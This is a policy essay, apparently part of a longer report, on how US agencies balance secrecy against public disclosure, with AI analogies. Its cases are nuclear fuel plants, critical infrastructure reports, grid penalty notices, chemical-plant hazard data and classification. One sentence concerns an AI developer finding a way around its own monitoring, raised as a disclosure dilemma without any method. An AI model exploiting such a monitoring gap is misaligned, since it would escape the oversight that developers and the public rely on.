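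Outsiders therefore have to rely on the inspectors, and there may soon be less inspection. American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* describes a staff plan to retire eight of the eleven procedures in the basic security inspection programme and fold their most important parts into two new ones. If a similar cut to safety inspections caused problems, the public could notice them from event reports, but for security problems it would have little more than a colour rating to go on.

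### The Erwin spill

In August 2004, the NRC also adopted a far broader policy for two factories that make nuclear fuel for the Navy, one owned by Nuclear Fuel Services in Erwin, Tennessee, and the other by BWX Technologies in Lynchburg, Virginia. The Federation of American Scientists' *Uranium spill hidden from public because of NRC policy* traces the policy to the discovery of protected information about the Navy's nuclear programme on the NRC's website. According to CBS News, officials sealed every document about the two companies, not just those containing the protected information, and stamped them "Official Use Only". They removed more than 1,740 documents from the public archive and also stamped the papers about the policy itself.

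On 6 March 2006, about 35 litres of highly enriched uranium solution leaked from a transfer line at Erwin into a glovebox (a sealed cabinet for handling dangerous material) and spilled onto the floor. A supervisor discovered the leak after seeing yellow liquid running into a hallway. World Nuclear News' *Military event revealed after over a year* reported that no workers were hurt. If too much of the liquid from such a spill collects in one place, it can start a nuclear chain reaction. The radiation could kill anyone nearby, although the liquid wouldn't explode like a bomb. Facing South's *More revelations about Nuclear Fuel Services, Inc* (2007) called the spill potentially deadly and quoted a description of the outcome as "only a matter of luck".

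The NRC knew about the spill, investigated it and changed the terms of the factory's licence. The factory stayed closed for seven months, according to the *New York Times* report *Secrecy Shrouds Accident at Nuclear Plant* (Wald, 2007). The document that changed the licence gave the public 20 days to request a hearing. But it was marked for official use only, so the public could not read the changes or the notice of their right to a hearing, and no member of the public requested one.

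The spill came to light because of a different legal duty, which requires the NRC to tell Congress every year about "abnormal occurrences", the events it considers significant for public health or safety. Erwin was one of three in 2006. The commissioners held a special vote to name the factory despite their own policy. A local television station, WJHL, reported the story on 8 May 2007, according to a list of press coverage in the NRC's files, and the Associated Press soon revealed the secrecy policy as well. The list includes a reader's letter to the Johnson City paper headed "Security doesn't come in hiding info from those an accident might affect".

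By July, leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee were complaining that the NRC had gone well beyond protecting sensitive information and had also pulled harmless documents about the factory. Wald's story also circulated under the headline *Secrecy at Nuclear Agency Is Criticized by Lawmakers* (2007).

The NRC quickly gave way, and on 19 July it released documents about the spill, including the order setting out what the company had agreed to do. Its announcement, *NRC Releases Documents Concerning NFS Uranium Spill* (2007), noted that the order "does not identify current security issues", so it is hard to see why officials had hidden it. On 31 August the commissioners overturned the 2004 policy. The NRC's *NRC to Release Documents Regarding Nuclear Fuel Services and BWX Technologies* (2007) announced that staff would make many of the withheld documents public for both companies.

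This was overclassification on a large scale, and the limits in section 147 didn't prevent it. "Official Use Only" was an administrative marking, not a finding that a document contained Safeguards Information, so section 147 didn't require the NRC to keep its restrictions to a minimum or justify the policy to Congress. Even the old quarterly report would probably have left out the policy, since it covered only rules and orders under section 147. FOIA still applied, but requesters have to describe the records they want, which is difficult when the event, the documents and the policy are all secret.

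The annual report worked better because it selected events by their seriousness, regardless of how the paperwork was marked. But it was slow, and the people of Erwin waited fourteen months to learn about a spill in their town. The NRC still produces the report each year. The 2025 edition covered nine events, according to *Nine Nuclear 'Abnormal Occurrences' Detailed in 2025 Report* (2026), a summary by the policy-tracking service PRIA.

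### When a safety failure is also a security weakness

The obvious rule is to publish what failed and withhold what would help someone steal material or sabotage a plant. This would have settled most of the Erwin case, because a report can explain that a pipe leaked without revealing where the guards are posted. But some information both explains a failure and would help a thief or saboteur.

Operators must report, among other events, a single fault that disables two supposedly independent safety systems. Other plants urgently need to know about such a fault because they may have it too, which is also why it would interest a saboteur. The 60-day deadline helps a little, since the plant may have fixed the fault by the time the report appears, but other plants may not have. The NRC publishes these reports anyway, which is probably right because equipment fails far more often than anyone attacks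 a reactor. An AI developer that discovers a way around its monitoring faces a similar choice, but publishing is riskier because people attack AI models all the time and the developer may not have a reliable fix.

It is hard to decide whether the concentration of the uranium spilled at Erwin should be public. Without it, a writer for the Federation of American Scientists could only guess how close the spill had come to a chain reaction. But the concentration might also reveal something about how the Navy's fuel is made. In a case like that, the NRC could publish its conclusion about the danger and withhold the concentration, though readers would have to trust its calculations.

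Cyberattacks are also hard to classify, because an attack on a plant's computers can be both a safety failure and a security breach. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a separate rule for reporting them but says no plant has ever used it. Plants have instead reported such incidents under the ordinary safety or security rules. The June proposal would make this practice official, with the choice of rule depending on which function the attack affected. Since the NRC publishes safety reports much more freely than security reports, it could disclose one attack to the public but not a similar one.

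The same proposal would remove information from the public tier without changing any secrecy rule. A public regulation requires at least ten armed responders at a nuclear power plant, so anyone can debate whether ten is enough without knowing where the responders are stationed. The NRC wants to delete the number, partly to give operators more flexibility. Each plant would then work out how many responders it needs and set the number in a security plan that the public isn't allowed to read. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), from the campaign group the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues that the aim is "simply to save reactor owners money".

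## Critical infrastructure: confidentiality in return for voluntary reports

The NRC can demand information from nuclear plants because it licenses them. The federal government has no such power over many of the companies that run pipelines, water systems and computer networks, so it often has to ask them for information. When a company volunteers information about its weaknesses under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, the government promises to keep it confidential. Congress passed the Act as part of the law that created the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) after the attacks of September 2001.

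### The bargain of 2002

According to the Congressional Research Service (2003), the White House's draft would have exempted from FOIA only information about vulnerabilities. A House committee replaced this with a broader new category, critical infrastructure information, and added some protections that industry wanted. The category covers information about the security of critical systems that isn't customarily in the public domain. For example, it could cover a pipeline company's study of which valves an attacker would target, or its account of a break-in.

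The company must attach a statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection under the Act. DHS staff then "validate" the submission by checking that it meets the legal definition. They treat it as protected during the check and mark it as protected if it passes.

The U.S. Code's *Critical Infrastructure Information* part treats a submission as voluntary if the agency hasn't used a legal power to compel it. The definition excludes anything a company submits for a licence or permit, or during a regulatory proceeding. Sending a document to DHS also doesn't satisfy a duty to send it to someone else. A company therefore can't use the Act to avoid reporting to its own regulator.

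A valid submission is exempt from FOIA, and so is the identity of the company that sent it. State and local governments that receive a copy can't release it under their own records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, according to the statute summary in PolicyRisk's *Protection of voluntarily shared critical infrastructure information*. Federal officials may use it for the Act's purposes, such as analysing threats, and for criminal investigations. A federal regulator that comes across it can't base a fine on it. Officials can still give it to Congress, and they can issue public warnings if they protect the source.

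An official who deliberately leaks a submission faces up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Act has no matching penalty for an official who protects information that should be public.

The secrecy covers only the submission, not the underlying facts, and this is the main limit on the arrangement. A regulator, a journalist or someone suing the company can use the same information if they lawfully get it another way. A company that tells DHS about a crack in its dam gains no immunity for the crack. But this limit mostly helps people who already suspect there is a crack and know whom to ask.

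### The map that Santa Clara County was selling

Officials in Santa Clara County, California, tried to use the Act to withhold a map that they were already selling. The map, a digital database of property boundaries and addresses, cost more than $150,000, according to AECCafe's *Appeals Court Rejects Santa Clara County's Basemap Data Sale* (2009). The California First Amendment Coalition, which campaigns for open government, requested a copy under the state's public records law. Its lawyer said in the First Amendment Coalition's *CFAC v. Santa Clara County* that cheap access would help people judge how officials handled tax assessments, zoning exceptions and property development.

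In 2007 a trial judge ordered the county to release the map, rejecting its arguments that the files were software and contained trade secrets. The county then took the case to the state appeals court, where it cited copyright and a general public-interest exemption in state law. It also argued that the 2002 Act overrode California law and prohibited the map's release, because the county had submitted the map to DHS and DHS had validated it as protected.

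The appeals court rejected all three in February 2009. McAdams (2009), writing for the court in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court of Santa Clara County*, acknowledged that the case raised "weighty questions of first impression". The federal argument failed because the county had submitted the map to DHS rather than received it from DHS. The Act and the DHS rules restrict governments that receive protected information from DHS, but not the party that submitted it, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *California court orders release of county map data* explains.

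The county's lawyer, Robert Nakamae, told CP&DR, a planning newsletter, that the ruling disregarded DHS's validation and created "a gaping loophole" because anyone could now get such information from whoever had submitted it. He was right that people could get it that way, but the Act is meant to work like that. If the county had won, any local government could have put an embarrassing record beyond the reach of state law by sending a copy to DHS. The map was also probably not much of a secret, since anyone could buy it for $150,000.

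The ruling helps only when the submitter is subject to a records law. A private company isn't, so once it has submitted a document under the Act, the public can't get that document from DHS or from the company.

### From voluntary to compulsory reports

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers a similar trade for more technical information. Companies can share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that hackers are using, with the government or each other. According to PolicyRisk, the Act doesn't require companies to share, and nobody can sue them for sharing if they follow its procedures. What they share with the government is exempt from FOIA, and regulators generally can't use it against them. The public loses little from this secrecy, because an indicator mostly describes the attacker rather than the company's failings.

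The 2015 Act is temporary, and Congress has struggled to renew it. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). It was due to expire again on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding law has extended it until 11 December. Banks, utilities and others want an extension through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). But Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The federal government's new clearinghouse for software flaws found with AI also depends on the Act's protections (Protect Democracy, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, 2026).

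In 2022, after attacks on the software company SolarWinds and the Colonial Pipeline, Congress decided that voluntary reporting wasn't enough and passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Companies will have to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours once the government finishes the detailed rule. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, missed the statutory deadline for the rule. It then aimed for September 2026, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), a blog post by the email security company Paubox, gives 1 October as the date CISA sent the rule there. The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's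 *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). In the meantime, CISA has added more technical questions to its existing incident reporting form.

Although these reports will be compulsory, Congress gave them much the same protection as voluntary ones, including an exemption from FOIA. PolicyRisk's summary adds that a report can't by itself be the basis for a lawsuit, and that regulators generally can't punish a company using information they obtained only from its report. CISA must remove the company's identity before sharing the information with other infrastructure owners or the public.

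As with other compulsory reports, the best argument for this secrecy is that it may encourage companies to disclose more. Congress also denied the protection to companies that say nothing until CISA subpoenas them, and CISA can pass their answers to regulators or prosecutors.

Removing a company's name from a report protects its identity best when hundreds of companies could have sent it. This would protect a frontier AI developer much less, because almost any useful description of the model or the incident would narrow the possible senders to one or two companies.

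### The power to keep grid information secret

In the electricity industry, regulators have extended this anonymity to companies that broke the rules. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, created its own category of protected information after September 2001. FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003) set up a procedure for people who needed material they couldn't get through FOIA. Congress gave the category a firmer legal basis in the 2015 FAST Act. Information that FERC designates is now exempt from disclosure under FOIA's Exemption 3 and under state and local records laws.

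Congress attached better safeguards to this power than to most. FERC must separate protected passages from the rest of a document wherever feasible, so the doubts about whether agencies must do this for Exemption 3 records shouldn't arise here. A designation lasts five years at most unless FERC renews it, and FERC must lift it sooner if the information could no longer help anyone harm the grid. FERC can't withhold anything from Congress. When someone bound by a FERC order challenges a designation, the judge must read the documents in private, which is optional in an ordinary FOIA case.

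FERC can avoid some of these limits by not deciding. When a company or industry body asks for protection, FERC keeps the information secret without ruling on whether it qualifies. Under FERC's rules, information also stays secret after its designation lapses until an official decides to release it, so the five-year limit has little effect unless somebody asks for the information.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, enforces the grid's cybersecurity standards under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and sends FERC a notice of each penalty. From July 2010, its public notices described the violation and how the company had fixed it, but called the company an "unidentified registered entity". The one exception was a federal power agency whose identity mattered to the legal argument. FERC and NERC's *Joint Staff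 White Paper on Notices of Penalty* (2019) acknowledges that FERC staff didn't assess any of NERC's requests for secrecy until 2018, when someone first used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to ask for a name.

### Naming the utilities that were fined

Many more requests followed, and FERC staff had to consider each name separately. They asked whether the name, combined with the details already in the public notice, would help someone plan an attack. They released a few names, for example where a company had broken an administrative rule that no longer existed.

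In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed reversing which parts of a penalty notice were public. Existing notices described the violation but withheld the company's name. Future notices would have a public cover letter giving the company's name, the standard it had broken and the size of the penalty. A confidential attachment would describe the violation and the fix, and NERC would file the notice only after the company had fixed the problem. NERC could still ask to withhold a name in an unusual case. The staffs conceded that naming a company might attract more scanning and phishing, but thought the cover letter wouldn't tell hackers how to get in. They also worried that under the existing system an employee could leak a name, or a reader could work it out from the details, which would connect the company to the published description of its violation.

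The proposal drew 77 sets of comments. The IRC (2019), a council of grid operators, agreed that naming violators could attract hackers and asked for changes. Five trade associations argued that transparency "also can benefit malicious actors", according to Utility Dive.

In September 2020 the staffs reversed their position and decided to treat the entire notice as protected, including the name, and NERC stopped posting even redacted versions, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Staff Reverse Course, Opt for Confidentiality on CIP Violations* (2020). The public, which had asked for the names, therefore lost access to the other details too.

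The security argument has some force. A company that has broken security rules once may be careless in other ways, so its name could help attackers even after it has fixed the violation. Withholding names is easier to defend for the older notices than for new ones, because the details of the older violations are already public. FERC's spokesperson also told Utility Dive that the law relies on large penalties, not public scrutiny, to make companies comply.

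On the other side, Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen pointed out that customers pay for almost all of a utility's cybersecurity through their bills. He also said there had been no reported spike in attacks on Duke Energy or Pacific Gas & Electric after the press named them in 2019. The lack of a reported spike is weak evidence, because it covers only two companies and attacks often go unreported. The staffs' case for the reversal was not much stronger. They said the comments "demonstrate" the risk, but many of those comments were predictions from the companies that stood to be named.

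Michael Mabee, a grid security campaigner who spent two decades handling FOIA requests for the federal government, sued FERC for the names in November 2019. In its *Eighth Determination Letter* (2020), FERC refused to release a batch of them under Exemption 3 and another exemption for law enforcement records that could endanger someone's life or safety. The two sides were still arguing in January 2025. By then, FERC had released 141 names and refused 1,349, according to the *Fifth Declaration of Michael Mabee* (2025).

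Mabee's best example is a pair of notices that NERC filed on the same day in July 2010, about two companies that had broken the same standard on staff training and access. NERC reported that both had fixed the problem. FERC released one company's name in 2019 and refused to release the other's in 2021. The fixes differed, so FERC may have had a reason to treat the companies differently, but it is hard to think of one that would still matter after ten years. Mabee also notes that NERC publishes a list of all 1,744 companies it oversees, with the job each does on the grid. An attacker could use that list to find the companies that matter, but it doesn't show which have been careless.

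### What the public loses without the name

Without names, customers and state officials can't tell whether their own utility keeps breaking the rules. State commissions decide which costs a utility may pass on to its customers, and Mabee says that in several cases utilities have asked to pass on their fines without customers knowing. Investors can't take a bad record into account either, and a company that doesn't fear publicity has only the fine to worry about.

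Withholding companies' names also makes it harder to judge the regulator. A $100,000 penalty might be severe for a small rural utility but trivial for a large one. Outsiders can't see whether NERC, which the industry funds, is lenient with its biggest members or fines the same company every year for the same failing. By contrast, when the NRC announces a security finding, it names the nuclear plant but withholds the details.

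Withholding names for security reasons can also conceal violations that have nothing to do with security. Mabee lists four cases in which NERC combined cybersecurity violations with failures to manage trees and other plants near power lines in a single notice, and FERC withheld the company's name from the whole notice. People who live near those lines have an obvious interest in knowing which company failed to manage the plants, while that information is of no interest to hackers. The segregation duty ought to prevent this, but it is difficult to apply when the same company committed both violations. NERC could file the two types of violation in separate notices.

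Other utilities mainly need to know what went wrong so that they can check their own systems, and they don't need the violator's name for that. Customers and legislators mainly need the name rather than the technical details. FERC still gives utilities some of what they need, since its staff publish general lessons from confidential cybersecurity audits, most recently described in Troutman Pepper Locke's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025*. It could also inform customers and legislators by publishing a list of violators and fines after a few years, without linking them to individual lessons. An attacker would learn from the list that a company had once broken a rule, but not which weakness to look for or whether any remained.

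## Chemical plants: reading rooms and expiring secrecy claims

When FERC's staff decided whether to release a utility's name, they asked whether it would help an attacker. For chemical plants, Congress made officials also assess how much safer people would be if the information were public. That assessment led to a network of reading rooms where anyone can read about a plant's worst possible accident but can't photocopy the information. A separate chemicals law puts an expiry date on companies' secrecy claims.

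### Why the worst cases nearly went online

The Clean Air Act requires plants that hold large quantities of extremely hazardous chemicals to send a risk management plan to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). One part of the plan, the off-site consequence analysis, estimates what an accident could do outside the plant, including in the worst case. It gives the distance a toxic cloud could travel, the number of people living within that distance, and the kinds of buildings there.

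Congress wanted the public to have these plans, and EPA designed an electronic form so that it could post them online. This would save work, since the rule covered more than 15,000 plants. EPA also expected public access to prevent accidents. EPA and the Department of Justice explain in *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements; Risk Management Programs Under the Clean Air Act* (2000) that regulations alone can't guarantee safety, but people who know about a hazard can press the plant and local officials to reduce it. A plant might store less of a chemical, for example, or switch to a safer one.

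The FBI and other security agencies objected that anyone in the world could anonymously search the database for the best targets. EPA held back the worst-case analyses and posted the rest of the plans. But anyone could still use FOIA to request the whole database in electronic form.

### The 1999 balancing exercise

In August 1999 Congress closed the gap for at least a year with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The Act gave the President that year to assess how much posting the analyses would increase the risk of terrorism and other crime, and how much publicity would encourage plants to prevent accidents. The President then had to issue a rule, based on both assessments, that minimised the likelihood of accidental and criminal chemical releases. The President delegated both tasks to the Attorney General and the head of EPA.

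On the security side, the Department of Justice's *Assessment of the Increased Risk of Terrorist or Other Criminal Activity* (2000) concluded that the analyses would help someone choose a target or maximise the damage, and that nobody had yet put comparable information online in one searchable place. No attack of this kind had succeeded in the United States, but the police had recently stopped two plots, and incidents in Bosnia had shown that explosives could cause large chemical releases. One commenter objected that by this logic baseball schedules and stadium capacities were dangerous too. The agencies replied that a chemical plant, unlike a stadium, can itself be used as a weapon.

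To assess the benefits of disclosure, EPA looked at the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of factories' pollution. Factories that the press had labelled the worst polluters later cut their emissions significantly more than others. Critics pointed to other causes, such as cost savings and regulation. The heaviest polluters also have the most room to cut, though EPA found the same pattern among factories with fairly low emissions that had received bad press. This is reasonable evidence that publicity leads factories to pollute less, but the inventory covers actual emissions, while a worst-case analysis describes an accident that will probably never happen.

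EPA and the Department of Justice never put the two risks on a common scale, saying they had too little data to estimate how many deaths each option would cause or prevent. They favoured caution for two reasons. An attack designed to cause maximum damage would probably be much worse than an accident, and posting the analyses would create the danger immediately, while plants would take time to become safer. The second reason looks weak now that the rule has lasted 26 years. The first is stronger, but it depends on how likely an attack is, which the agencies couldn't estimate.

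Still, officials had to write down the case for public disclosure and answer 68 sets of public comments before they settled on a restriction. The NRC did neither before it sealed the files of two nuclear fuel factories in 2004.

### How the reading rooms work

The Justice Department was mainly worried about people collecting the analyses in bulk and anonymously. A resident needs to read about only a few plants and has little reason to stay anonymous, so the agencies let the public read the analyses but made them slow to collect.

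The Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart B—Public Access* requires at least 50 reading rooms around the country. A visitor shows photo identification, signs a sheet that the room keeps for three years, and certifies that they haven't already reached the monthly limit of ten plants. Lying about this can be a crime. Visitors can take notes, but they can't photocopy the analyses or take them away. The agencies accepted that someone might post their notes online, but expected the notes to carry less authority than a government document and to be hard to turn into a database.

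Visitors can read the analyses for ten plants a month, a limit chosen because 82% of the counties with any such plants had ten or fewer. That might not be enough in industrial areas, so visitors can also read the analyses for all the plants in their own emergency planning district, and for plants outside it whose accidents could reach it.

People who only want to know whether a toxic release or other accident at one or more plants could reach their home can enter their address in an online tool, which relies on the plants' own estimates. Plants also had to give the public one summary, at a meeting or in a notice, by February 2000. They can still publish their full analyses, and by August 2000 about 1,000 had told EPA that they had released theirs without restriction.

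Emergency planners and other officials can get the full analyses for their work. They can tell the public what an analysis contains and let people read local ones, but they can't hand out copies. EPA (2013) warns them of criminal penalties for breaking these rules. Only wilful violations are crimes, but several local officials told the agencies in 2000 that fear of prosecution had kept them from even requesting the analyses, so some emergency planners went without the extra information the rule was meant to give them.

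### Twelve visitors a year

Hardly anyone uses the rooms. According to EPA's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information*, the government set up 55 of them, and EPA counted 36 visits from 2022 to 2024, or 12 a year. Most visits are to the room at EPA's Washington headquarters. EPA also contacted several state and local agencies that hold the analyses, and none had recorded a visitor. EPA values the time that the public spends at federal reading rooms at $533 a year in total. Its proposal to change public access (EPA 2026) appears to misstate the limit as ten plants a year.

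One reason is distance, since EPA concedes that the rooms generally aren't near the communities at risk. EPA also says a public website, Right-to-Know, has made visits less necessary, though visits were already falling before the pandemic. But inconvenience can't be the whole explanation, because the online address tool requires no travel and EPA expects only about 322 queries a year. Most people who live near these plants probably don't know that either service exists.

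The rooms also prevent the sorting that made the pollution database effective. Reporters could rank factories by emissions and name the worst, but a visitor who reads ten analyses a month on paper would need almost a century to get through the 11,510 plants registered in 2023. A sortable list would help both journalists and terrorists find the most dangerous plants, and no access rule can fully separate these uses because both need the same ranking. The law does provide access for qualified researchers, who could publish findings about the industry without publishing the list.

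It is hard to tell whether the rooms have prevented an attack. EPA cites a study that found no terrorist event in North America's process industries, excluding transport and pipelines, since the 1970s. That period includes more than two decades before the rooms opened, so the finding is weak evidence of their effect. Accidents are much more common. Between 2014 and 2023, plants covered by the programme had 335 accidents with offsite effects such as injuries, evacuations or property damage. The rooms probably made it harder to assemble a national list of targets, but they eliminated nearly all the benefit that EPA had predicted from publicity.

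They may also provide less security than they used to. In 2000 the agencies acknowledged that outsiders could calculate similar estimates from public sources, but thought this would take "significant effort and know-how". AI can now do much of that work.

### The map EPA took down

The 1999 law restricts only the worst-case analyses. Congress left the rest of each plan open, including the names of the chemicals, the plant's accident history and its emergency arrangements, but EPA has repeatedly changed its mind about how easy this information should be to get. A 2017 rule required plants to give hazard information to anyone who asked. EPA repealed that requirement in 2019, citing terrorism, and restored a narrower version in 2024 for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a plant. About 90% of the worst-case scenarios for toxic releases reach no further than that.

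EPA also launched an online Public Data Tool on 1 March 2024, according to the Coalition to Prevent Chemical Disasters' *Coalition calls for reinstatement of public data tool* (2025). The tool let people find plants on a map but never included the worst-case analyses. EPA shut it down in April 2025, according to The Lever's *The Government’s Chemical Disaster Tracking Tool Just Went Dark* (2025). The American Chemistry Council and other industry groups had asked for its removal on security grounds, according to Environmental Health News' *EPA removes public access to chemical plant hazard data amid industry pressure*. EPA administrator Lee Zeldin has argued that the 2024 rule made plants "more vulnerable to attack".

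EPA gave that as a reason for reopening the rule. In February 2026 it proposed restoring the tool without the map, limiting searches to county or plant name, and ending the plants' duty to answer requests. Removing the map seems unlikely to stop an attacker, who could use a plant's name to look up its address. EPA also admits it knows of no new data linking this kind of disclosure to crime.

The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, a network of researchers, opposes the change. Writing for the network in *Proposed Rule Doesn’t Consider the Latest Research, Threats to Communities*, Chernila and Pacenza (2026) object that EPA still relies on the Justice Department's assessment from 2000. They also note that EPA estimates the information duties cost $12.8 million a year, which they calculate is about $1,112 per plant. As an example of the harm, they cite an explosion at Valero's refinery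 in Port Arthur, Texas, in March 2026, when the refinery's plan was no longer online. Neighbours could still have visited a reading room or filed a FOIA request, but neither would have helped much during the explosion.

The tool was still offline in July, according to EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information*. On 12 November, The Atlanta Focal's *EPA Proposal Could Weaken Chemical Safety Transparency Two Years After BioLab Fire* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. Residents can ask their local emergency planning committee instead, but in a 2023 survey about a third of these committees were inactive or of unknown status. EPA has asked for comments on closing the tool permanently, although it acknowledged in 2022 that FOIA might require it to post records that people keep requesting.

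Congress has required officials to weigh security against safety only once, in 2000. That assessment, written before most Americans had broadband, still supports restrictions in 2026, including on information that the 1999 law did not restrict.

### Secrecy claims that expire

Congress avoided that mistake in its treatment of company secrets under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US law on industrial chemicals. Companies that send information to EPA under the Act can claim parts of it as confidential business information, a category similar to the one in FOIA's Exemption 4. They can even claim a chemical's identity, and the public then sees only a generic name.

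Until Congress reformed the Act in June 2016, EPA had no general duty to review these claims, and they had no fixed end date. A company must now justify most claims when it makes them. EPA then has 90 days to review every claim to hide the identity of a chemical already on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need justification. If EPA rejects a claim, it must give the company written reasons, and the company can appeal to a federal court. Most claims expire after ten years unless the company justifies them again.

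Companies can't use secrecy claims to hide a study's health and safety findings, though Chemical Processing's *Beware* notes that they can claim secrecy for details such as its sponsor and laboratory. The reform also widened access to confidential information, including for doctors and emergency staff, who may need to know what a patient has inhaled. When EPA agrees to keep a chemical's identity secret, it gives the chemical a unique identifier so readers can tell which documents concern the same substance.

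### What the reviews found

EPA's reviews suggest that overclaiming is common. By April 2025 it had made final decisions in 10,693 cases, according to its *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program*. It approved all the reviewed claims in 6,483 of them, denied all of them in 3,042, and reached a mixed decision in the remaining 1,168. So companies lost at least partly in 39% of these cases, and they withdrew all their claims in another 573. Some denied claims may have covered real secrets that the company failed to justify. But these companies knew they would have to give reasons, so the share of weak claims may well have been higher before 2016, when claims faced less scrutiny.

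The rate also depends on how closely EPA examines the claims. By June 2019 it had approved 523 cases and denied five outright, according to figures reproduced by Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm. A year later EPA reported 882 approvals and 602 denials. EPA had probably changed its methods or reached a different kind of case, since companies can't have become that much less honest in a year. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, had examined an early batch of 667 decisions and complained that the published explanations were boilerplate. EPA had approved 97.8% of the claims in that batch in whole or in part.

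EPA has fallen behind on reviewing secrecy claims. It listed 17,364 cases as still under review in April 2025, although its categories add up to almost 10,000 more than its stated total. If the total is right, the backlog could be as low as about 7,500. Either way, many claims have waited far longer than 90 days. EPA also had to move its deadline from February 2024 to February 2026 for reviewing older claims about the identities of chemicals in use, and computer problems delayed some decisions. As in a slow FOIA lawsuit, the delay rewards overclaiming because the information stays secret in the meantime.

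### Whether expiry works

An expiry date helps with the backlog because claims can lapse without EPA ever reviewing them. A claim expires ten years after the company made it unless the company acts to keep the information secret. Under the old system, the information stayed secret until EPA acted.

The first claims reached their limit on 22 June 2026. EPA (2026) had published a list of the claims due to expire that summer and said it would update it monthly. Bergeson & Campbell's *TSCA CBI Re-substantiation* sets out the timetable. EPA must warn a company at least 60 days before a claim expires, the company must apply for an extension at least 30 days before, and EPA must decide before the claim expires. A successful application extends the claim for another ten years.

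For companies, the main burden is paperwork, along with the risk of losing a valuable secret if they miss a deadline. EPA may have the harder job. It expects expiry to affect several thousand submissions by the end of 2027, according to Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation*. It may have only a month to decide on each extension request while it works through the old cases. If it approves requests without much thought, companies will be able to keep their secrecy claims by filing a form once a decade.

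It is too early to tell whether that will happen, because the first claims expired less than six months ago. The best sign of success would be companies letting claims lapse because the information no longer matters to them. A similar rule for AI would need a limit much shorter than ten years, because a developer would replace its models many times in that period. Claims that companies don't have to justify never expire, so companies can keep that information secret for as long as they like.

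## Classified information and the checks on overclassification

EPA officials check a chemical company's secrecy claims, but government officials decide for themselves what to classify, and nearly everyone who can check those decisions is another official. The US government has used this system for more than seventy years, leaving a long record of how well officials police their own secrecy.

### Who may classify, and for how long

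Presidents, rather than Congress, have set most of the rules on classified information. The current ones are in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, publishes and oversees the order.

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 sets four conditions for classifying information. The official must have the authority to classify. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must fall into one of eight categories, such as weapons systems, intelligence sources or the vulnerabilities of important infrastructure. The official must also be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The expected damage determines the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage,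 and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". An official who has significant doubt about the need to classify information is supposed to leave it unclassified.

Few people have the authority to make original classification decisions. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) counts 1,661. But anyone with a clearance who quotes or summarises a classified document must carry over its marking, which is called derivative classification. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, the last government-wide figures are from 2017, when ISOO reported 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones. One poor original decision can therefore affect many documents, because people must copy the marking whether or not they agree with it.

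The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. These bans are hard to enforce because they depend on motive, and an official who wants to hide a blunder can often also point to some damage that disclosure would cause. The order gives nobody rights they can enforce in court, but a requester can still sue under FOIA, where the judge decides whether Exemption 1 applies.

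An official who classifies something must also set a date or event for its release. The default is ten years if they can't choose an earlier date or event, and they can extend it to 25. The main exceptions are the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

### Private information and nuclear weapons data

The ownership condition matters most to AI developers. Officials can't classify a company's training method or test results just because disclosing them would be dangerous. But a government contractor that produces something it believes should be classified must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. The Pentagon could therefore classify the results of a test that a developer ran for it, but not the results of the same test run for the developer's own purposes.

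Officials can also classify their own writing about a company's model. They can classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something damaging. For example, a government table comparing several developers' models could be classified even if every score in it was public.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 has no ownership condition, and the executive order doesn't change it. The Act covers "Restricted Data", which means all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, or the use of such material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because no official has to decide that a particular document is dangerous for it to be classified. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the data or how, so read literally, it covers a bomb design that a physicist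 works out at home from textbooks.

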